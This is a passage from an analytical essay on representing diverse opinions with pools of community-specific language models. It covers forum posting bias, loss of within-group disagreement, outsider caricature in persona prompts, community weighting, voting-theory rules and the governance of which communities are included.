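Replacing the six political models with the continental ones made most results worse. With ChatGPT as the aggregator, the distance from the answers of American groups rose from 0.346 to 0.475, as expected. The distance from national surveys around the world also rose slightly, from 0.316 to 0.322, although the continental models should have helped there. A pool that mixed political and continental models reduced the distance from the national surveys to 0.300 and raised the coverage of listed values from 29.0% to 37.8%. The mixed pool presumably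 had more members, so some of its gain could come from giving the aggregator more comments.

Feng and colleagues also tried adding a single model to the political pool. An Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and an African one reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%, without making the match worse for unrelated countries. A 6.7% reduction would lower ChatGPT's distance for Nigeria from 0.321 to about 0.30. This small effect isn't surprising if the seven models had equal weights, because six-sevenths of the answer about Nigeria would still come from models trained on mostly American text. They don't report the effect of adding a seventh political model instead, so the benefit of the African text itself is uncertain.

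The text came from *CultureBank*, a collection by Shi, Li and colleagues (2024). They gathered 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts tagged as about culture shock or cultural differences, and added material from Reddit. Language models extracted what the comments reported about a group's behaviour, clustered similar reports, and summarised every cluster of at least five. This produced about 23,000 short descriptions. One says that people in Japan don't tip, and another says that some people in South Africa are frustrated at having to work out prices and taxes separately, while others aren't.

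An African model trained on such material can represent customs that English-speaking TikTok and Reddit users associate with African countries. That is quite different from representing what Nigerians think about the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, such as those on immigrants and jobs. Shi and colleagues also filtered out offensive and controversial content, which is sensible for a guide to customs but may remove the disputes that an opinion survey asks about. The comments also may not come from Africans, since people often write about culture shock after moving somewhere new.

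Even with better text, a single model for Africa could hide differences between countries. If 80% of Nigerians and 40% of Kenyans agree with a statement, a model that gives the average, 60%, is 20 points off for each country. The aggregator's prompt also names the country, so it may correct the answer using information about Kenya from its own training, but then the African model has contributed little. Africa has more than fifty countries, and the two that Feng and colleagues tested both use English as an official language. People who speak only Hausa or Amharic are much less likely to appear in the text.

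### People who belong but don't post

Even in a well-chosen forum, the text comes only from the people who write. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of Facebook comments, cites a finding by Gibson that the most active 1% of commenters wrote 34.5% of all comments, and the most active 10% wrote 66.8%. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) points out that, for news sites, such figures understate the inequality because they leave out people who read without commenting. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (Theologis, Gionis and colleagues, 2026) starts from this asymmetry to model mathematically how opinions spread.

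Ordinary training gives every word about the same weight, so someone who writes 500 comments influences a community model about 500 times as much as someone who writes one comment of the same length. A developer can train on only a limited number of comments from each member, which reduces the influence of the most active members but adds no information about members who don't comment.

A community's text represents its members less well when silent members hold different opinions from those who post. Zhao and colleagues found that on r/politics, a large Reddit forum, 74.4% of the links that members shared leaned liberal, while only 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. The comparison is rough because the forum accepts links only from approved news outlets, and people may share an article without agreeing with it.

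To find out why forum posts differ from members' views, researchers asked members of twelve political forums to imagine a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed their view. When members thought most of the forum agreed with them, they said they would probably share their view in 47.2% of cases, compared with 27.9% when they thought they were in the minority. The difference was largest for affirmative action. Drone warfare was the only topic on which people who thought they were in the minority were more willing to speak.

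These rates could account for much of the gap on r/politics. If all the liberals there felt they were in the majority and everyone else felt outnumbered, the liberal share of posts would be

0.586 × 0.472 / (0.586 × 0.472 + 0.414 × 0.279) = 0.71

This is close to the 74.4% of links. But the rates come from 439 responses by only 58 people, who were predicting their own behaviour. Moderators also change the text by removing submissions, between 16.0% and 41.5% of them in these forums. People with minority views said they were less likely to post where moderators removed more.

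Posters also differ from other members in how strongly they feel. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used ANES surveys to compare people who use Facebook and Twitter with those who post about politics there. On both platforms, people who liked their own party much more than the other posted most. This may be one reason the Republican model in CommunityLM was harsher about Fauci than Republicans were.

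The date of the text also affects how well it represents a community. In 2020, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in political posting on Twitter. By 2024, Republicans were slightly ahead, although Twitter's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. A model trained on all of Twitter's political posts would therefore have shifted from leaning Democratic to leaning Republican in four years, while the partisan makeup of the users changed much less.

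### How disagreement inside a community disappears

A community model can also hide disagreement among the people who do post. Suppose communities A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, and 60% of A, 55% of B and 10% of C want fewer immigrants. Support in the whole population is then

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 48.5%

Now suppose the system reports each community's majority view with complete certainty. A and B count as fully in favour and C as fully against, so the weighted mixture turns an almost even split into 50% + 30% + 0% = 80% support. This is the combined weight of A and B, and it would be the same whether support within them were 51% or 99%.

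A standard formula shows how much disagreement this removes. If p is support in the population, pᵢ is support in community i and wᵢ is that community's weight, then

p(1 − p) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²

The left side is half the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree. The right side splits it into disagreement within communities and differences between them. In the example, 0.250 = 0.212 + 0.038, so about 85% of the disagreement is within communities. A system whose models each assign all probability to one answer discards that 85%.

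In *Modular Pluralism*, aligned ChatGPT's answers to OpinionQA were close to certain when it read only one community's comment. Their entropy was 0.35, about that of a two-option answer split 90 to 10. The full pool's entropy was about twice that, so much of its spread probably came from differences between the communities' answers. With the base model, one comment gave an entropy of 1.05, almost the same as the full pool. The base model therefore spread its probability more widely for each community, but that spread could be random uncertainty rather than the community's real range of opinion.

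One remedy is to generate many comments for each community instead of one, and have the aggregator answer after each comment. CommunityLM did something similar with its 1,000 completions, but kept only their average sentiment. This remedy helps only if the community model produces the members' different opinions in roughly the right proportions. It also multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

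### Groups as outsiders see them

Language models often learn about a group from people outside it. People rarely state their race or disability when they write online, and a passage that mentions blind people may well be by someone who can see. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests whether models told to speak as members of a group sound more like members or like outsiders imitating them.

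Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also prompted four models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of each identity. They collected 100 responses for each group and source, and used six measures to compare the models' answers with both sets of human answers.

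When asked what it is like to be a member of a group in American society, the models gave answers that, for some groups, were mostly closer to the outsiders' imitations. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per group. The answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Political questions had 48 comparisons per group, and the answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. The effect didn't appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. The six measures are all based on the same answers, so these counts overstate the independent evidence.

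GPT-4, imitating a person with impaired vision, answered a question about immigration by explaining that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. Someone who actually has impaired vision would be more likely to discuss immigration itself.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, the two GPT models typically used only three in 100 responses. For example, the models often described being non-binary as a struggle to have others respect one's pronouns, while participants pointed out that non-binary people use different pronouns and disagree about who counts. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, turned GPT-4's text into nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Prompting with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of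 the label "Black man" usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants but didn't remove the problem.

Wang and colleagues tested persona prompts on models from 2023 and make no claim about models trained on text linked to its writers' identities. Community models might therefore avoid the outsider's view if they learn from what members wrote. A forum's posts include some text by members, but the continental models may have learned largely from outsiders. The flattening is harder to avoid because Wang and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards a model for the most likely continuation, and community models are trained the same way.

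### People who belong to several communities

A pool of community-specific models treats communities as separate, but an immigrant who rents a flat belongs to both the tenants and the immigrants. Averaging the models for the two groups doesn't give her view. Suppose 70% of native-born tenants, 20% of immigrant tenants and 40% of immigrant homeowners want fewer immigrants. If three in ten tenants are immigrants, 55% of all tenants want fewer. If half of immigrants rent, 30% of all immigrants do. The average of the two is 42.5%, more than twice the 20% among immigrant tenants.

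Overlap also complicates the community weights. Weighting each group by its size counts immigrant tenants twice and leaves out native-born homeowners. The weighted mixture describes a population correctly only when everyone belongs to exactly one community.

A developer could make a separate community for every combination of attributes, but two parties, four age groups, two sexes, five ethnic groups and five regions already give 400 combinations. If the quarter of a million partisan users in CommunityLM were divided evenly, each combination would have about 640 people, but in practice many would have hardly anyone. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that intersecting communities could bring new challenges, but they didn't test any such communities.

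The personas that Ashkinaze and colleagues draw from a survey avoid this difficulty because each one copies a real respondent's combination of attributes. But the model still has to infer what, say, a 35-year-old immigrant tenant would think, and Jang and colleagues' experiment with full life stories suggests that more detail doesn't make these inferences much better.

### Does a community model reduce people to their group?

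Essentialism is the belief that members of a group share a fixed nature that explains how they think. Any system that prompts a model for "the immigrant view" seems to encourage this belief, even if its answers are accurate on average. Wang and colleagues also found caricature in GPT-4, which opened some answers with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when prompted to speak as a Black woman.

They suggest avoiding demographic labels when the aim is only to collect varied ideas. On three brainstorming questions, random personas with details such as a pet's name and a favourite meal produced the widest range of answers from three of the four models. For the fourth, astrological signs and personality types worked well. These personas would be useful for thinking of ways an app might go wrong, but because they don't represent anybody, an official couldn't use them to learn how a policy affects asylum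 seekers.

One reply to the worry about essentialism is that people can share a situation without sharing a nature. The asylum seeker can't work because of a law that applies to everyone with the same legal status, and a system that ignored that status would miss the problem. Wang and colleagues accept a version of this point for questions about what it is like to belong to a group. They think the true answer to such questions depends partly on a person's social position, so replacing real members with a model does the most harm there.

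The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that members of a social group tend to share a perspective, meaning the experiences and questions they start from, but can reach different conclusions. Two asylum seekers might both start from the experience of waiting for a decision, yet disagree about whether the country should admit more people.

Young's account supports representing groups, but it only partly supports a pool that asks each community model for one comment, because a single comment presents a group's shared starting point as a shared conclusion. Several comments per community would fit the account better, as long as they disagreed where the members do. More exact labels would also help. "A common opinion among people who posted on this forum in 2019" is narrower than "the conservative view", and readers can more easily judge whom it leaves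 out.

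## Who decides which communities are included and how much each counts?

A precise label shows whom a community model leaves out, but somebody still has to decide which communities get a model and how much each one counts. These decisions can change the answer even if every comment stays the same. In the earlier example about admitting fewer immigrants, the probability of "agree" was 0.8 after community A's comment, 0.5 after B's and 0.2 after C's. The rows below differ only in which communities are included and how they are weighted.

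| Pool | Weights | Probability of "agree" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | One third each | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 | 0.56 |
| A split into two models, B and C | One quarter each | 0.575 |
| A and B only | One half each | 0.65 |

### Splitting a community in two

Nobody's opinion changes in the third row. A developer might train one model on A's newspapers and another on A's forum. If both lead the aggregator to 0.8, A's outlook has half the total weight instead of a third. Splitting C instead would lower the result to 0.425.

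A related idea in voting theory is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of one option never changes whether another option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of diners who prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one by 52% to 48%. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split evenly, with 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

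Adding a copy there hurts the side it belongs to, whereas in a pool with equal weights it helps that side. Communities in a pool are also more like voters than options, so the closer match is false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by taking part several times under different names. A plain average of community models doesn't have this property.

Population weights solve the problem for exact splits. If A is 45% of the population, each half gets 22.5%, and the result stays at 0.56. But two forums may overlap by an unknown amount. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a scheme in which similar items share weight. It is mainly intended for AI benchmarks, where several tests can measure nearly the same skill, but it could also apply to communities. Every item keeps some weight, near-copies get nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy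 hardly affects the weights of distant items. A's two models would share about a third of the total weight, which brings the result back to about 0.50.

The scheme needs a measure of distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the user to choose. For communities, that choice is also open to dispute. A's newspapers and forum might be far apart in vocabulary but almost identical in survey answers. A measure based only on conclusions would also merge the farmer with the nurse, even though they oppose cuts for different reasons.

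### Which weights suit which aim

Population weights suit distributional pluralism. A system that predicts a poll should count each community by its share of the people polled, even though small communities then barely affect the result. If asylum seekers are 0.1% of the population, their model can change the result by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Equal weights are closer to Overton pluralism, where a reasonable view should be represented however few people hold it. The summary has no numerical weights, so in practice equal weighting means giving each view similar space. Equal weights estimate public opinion poorly because they count a community of fifty people as much as one of five million.

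Extra weight for those most affected doesn't fit any of the three aims exactly. The argument for it is that counting people doesn't account for how much each has at stake, as in the example of the chatbot and the Pell Grant. If a policy would mainly harm C, an operator might give C half the weight and A and B a quarter each, which lowers the result to 0.425. That number is no longer an estimate of what a population thinks, so the operator should show it beside the population-weighted figure. In an Overton answer, extra weight could mean explaining the affected people's reasons more fully. But people will disagree about who is most affected, and the tenant whose rent went up by a third could also claim extra weight.

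Steerable pluralism hardly needs weights, since one community supplies the whole answer. What matters there is whether the pool includes that community.

Democratic voting rules usually satisfy anonymity, which means the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. This rules out weighted votes. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether anonymity should apply to AI systems, because some contributors may have more experience and some may have been influenced by others.

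### Developers, operators and users

Developers usually decide first, because a pool needs members before anyone can use it. They also know what text is available and which models work. The main objection is that a few researchers have no mandate to decide whose views count. Developers can reply that they only set defaults, since an operator can change a pool's members and weights, but that reply holds only if they publish the defaults and let others change them.

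The organisation that deploys a system knows its audience better and has to answer for the results. But a ministry that wants to cut immigration could leave out asylum seekers. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets organisations choose which communities to include and how much each counts, but makes those choices visible. Its user is typically a practitioner or moderator, not the person whose comment is under review.

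Their system judges whether online comments are toxic. It was trained on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people, to predict how any of 17,280 individual raters would score a new comment. The practitioner decides the makeup of a twelve-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system then draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and reports the median result. Because the system models individuals, it can predict different scores for two women on the same jury, which a single model of all women couldn't do.

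Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for an imaginary platform, and Gordon and colleagues analysed sixteen of these juries. Compared with the raters in the original dataset, 74% of whom were White, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised the groups targeted in the sample comments. The moderators therefore mixed equal weights with extra weight for those affected.

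On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Raters disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed (46.4% of rating pairs, compared with 37.2% for the rest). However, the standard classifier was a different and less accurate model, which may explain some of the reversals. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of raters would have isolated the effect of changing who was on the jury. The groups with more seats also weren't asked whether they preferred the new decisions.

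Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a platform could blame its own policy on the jury. They reply that organisations should remain accountable, publish the composition of their juries, and let outsiders try other compositions. Their system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. The operator of a pool could similarly publish the smallest change in weights that would reverse its result. For example, if A, B and C have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, moving ten percentage points of weight from A to C lowers the result from 0.56 to an even split.

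Users could also choose for themselves, as they already do for steerable answers. The argument for this is that nobody else should decide whose views a person reads. However, users may pick only communities they agree with, so an assistant could show the default pool's answer next to the one from their chosen communities. Letting individuals choose is harder to defend when the result affects someone else, such as when a platform removes a comment.

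### The communities themselves

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) draws on a distinction between inclusion and participation. People whose text trains a model are included in it, but they don't participate if they have no say in how it behaves. A community that builds its own model can choose the training text and leave out posts by outsiders. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition system from recordings that Māori speakers contributed, and kept control of the data. The system transcribes speech and doesn't represent opinions, but it shows that a community organisation can develop a model itself.

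The main objection to letting communities decide is that many have nobody who can decide for them. A trade union has elected officers, but a forum's moderators may not have been elected, and conservatives as a whole have no representative body. Communities also have an incentive to ask for more weight, or to split into several communities to get it. One answer is to let them control their text and choose whether to take part, while somebody else sets the weights.

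Individual consent matters too, because someone who agreed to a forum's terms may not have expected a model to be trained to imitate the forum. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover private details from a system like theirs, such as a rater's sexual orientation, and suggest telling raters about this risk when collecting data. Community models could have the same problem, since CommunityLM's completions often repeated its training tweets. A model trained on an asylum seekers' support group could reveal a member's story, so the people who would benefit most from being represented may also be the most at risk of harm.

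A community can withdraw more easily from a pool of adapters than from a single large model, because the operator can delete that community's adapter. If a single member withdraws, the developer can retrain the adapter without the member's posts with little compute. Neither step removes what the shared base model learned from the same posts.

A community that refuses to take part can also strengthen the position it opposes. If C withdraws and the operator divides C's weight between A and B, the probability of "agree", which C opposes, rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The operator should therefore say that C is missing, because later stages can't recover views that were never in the pool, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn about KITA AI.

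### A representative public

In 2023, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to write principles for a single model. They chose participants to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. They used these principles in place of the list (a constitution) that developers write in a method called Constitutional AI. In this method, a model judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and those judgements serve as training data.

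Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant or hateful statements, which left 275. An algorithm sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and each statement received a score:

consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

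The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff score at 0.723. They also merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea wouldn't count more just because several people had submitted it.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, which supports the objection to leaving the choice to developers. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and about as good at maths and language. But on OpinionQA it was two to three points less representative of Americans in every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. A public vote on how a model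 should behave doesn't necessarily make the model's answers more like the public's. As *C3AI* (2025) points out, the experiment didn't measure how closely the model follows any particular principle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly addresses this. Suppose the larger group contains about two-thirds of participants, and 99% of its members agree with a statement, as do 60% of the smaller group. The statement has about 85% support overall, but it scores only 0.59 and fails. But a group can block a statement only if the algorithm recognises it as a group, and here it recognised just two. A community that makes up 0.1% of the population would have no members in about 37% of samples this size.

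The score also depends on how the algorithm divides people into groups. If 95% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.76 and passes. If the algorithm split the second group into two halves, each with 80% agreement, the score would be 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.61, and the statement would fail.

Much of this procedure could also be used to choose a pool of community models. An operator could define the relevant public, let a representative sample propose communities as well as vote on them, merge duplicates and publish the data. The consensus score would not transfer well, because it removes whatever divides the groups, and the pool is meant to represent those divisions. With such a score, each side could veto a model of its opponents. Consensus would work better for general rules, such as requiring every community model to disclose the source of its text. To find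 missing communities, the operator could ask participants whether any existing model represents their view.

### What voting theory can settle

Conitzer and colleagues make a broader case for social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. They expect it to make systems fairer, improve feedback on factual questions, win wider acceptance, and save developers from repeating known mistakes. But it doesn't provide a single correct rule. To adapt one of their examples, suppose 23 people rank communities A, B and C for the last place in a pool.

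| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. B wins under a third rule, ranked pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B. Each community wins under one of the three rules, so the outcome depends on which rule someone chooses.

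Another drawback of the Borda count is that it favours broadly acceptable options over those with both strong support and strong opposition, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains. A pool chosen this way could fill up with uncontroversial communities. Rules that choose several communities in proportion to their support seem more suitable, though very small groups can still be left out.

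Averaging also gives communities a reason to exaggerate. If C's organisers used only their most extreme text, and this lowered C's figure from 0.2 to 0, the equally weighted result would fall from 0.50 to 0.43. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the median resists this kind of exaggeration when people rate something on a scale, and here it would stay at 0.5. But a median doesn't estimate what share of a population agrees, so it can't simply replace the mixture for distributional pluralism.

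A fair vote on the pool also doesn't guarantee a fair answer. Voters could agree on every member and weight, and the aggregator could still drop half of the comments. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about preference training, where a reward model can combine preferences well and the language model trained with it can still fail to reflect them.

### Hateful and fringe communities

An open pool would also attract communities that most people would want to keep out. *Modular Pluralism* warns that hateful fringe groups might seek better representation, or that someone could train a community model on hateful posts. It proposes ensuring that nobody has engineered the models for malicious purposes. That would exclude deliberate sabotage, but it would still allow a model that faithfully represents a hateful forum.

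Any stricter rule requires a judgement about which views are reasonable, and avoiding a single central judgement was one reason for using a pool. A community's size isn't a good test, because a hateful view can be popular, while asylum seekers are few. A rule against threats and harassment covers conduct instead of opinions, but someone still has to decide whether a post about immigrants is harassment or a harsh argument. Public participation doesn't remove the need for such decisions either. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, the researchers removed hateful statements themselves.

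The effect of admitting a community depends on its weight. Suppose a fringe community that always leads the aggregator to "agree" joins A, B and C. With equal weights, the result rises from 0.50 to 0.625. If the newcomer gets 1% of the weight, in line with its share of the population, the result is 0.505. Operators who use population weights can therefore admit communities more freely. They may need to, since a poll forecast that leaves out repugnant opinions will be wrong. An Overton summary needs a stricter entry rule because, without population weights, one hateful comment among seven could take up a seventh of the answer.

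A community excluded from one pool can still be represented if it can build its own system. Conitzer and colleagues discuss separate systems for groups that disagree, but note that this can divide people unnecessarily and that a government may need one system for everyone. A government therefore has a stronger duty to explain its exclusions. Gordon and colleagues suggest as a model the American procedure for objecting when a lawyer removes a juror on improper grounds. An excluded community could likewise demand the reason and appeal to someone other than the operator.
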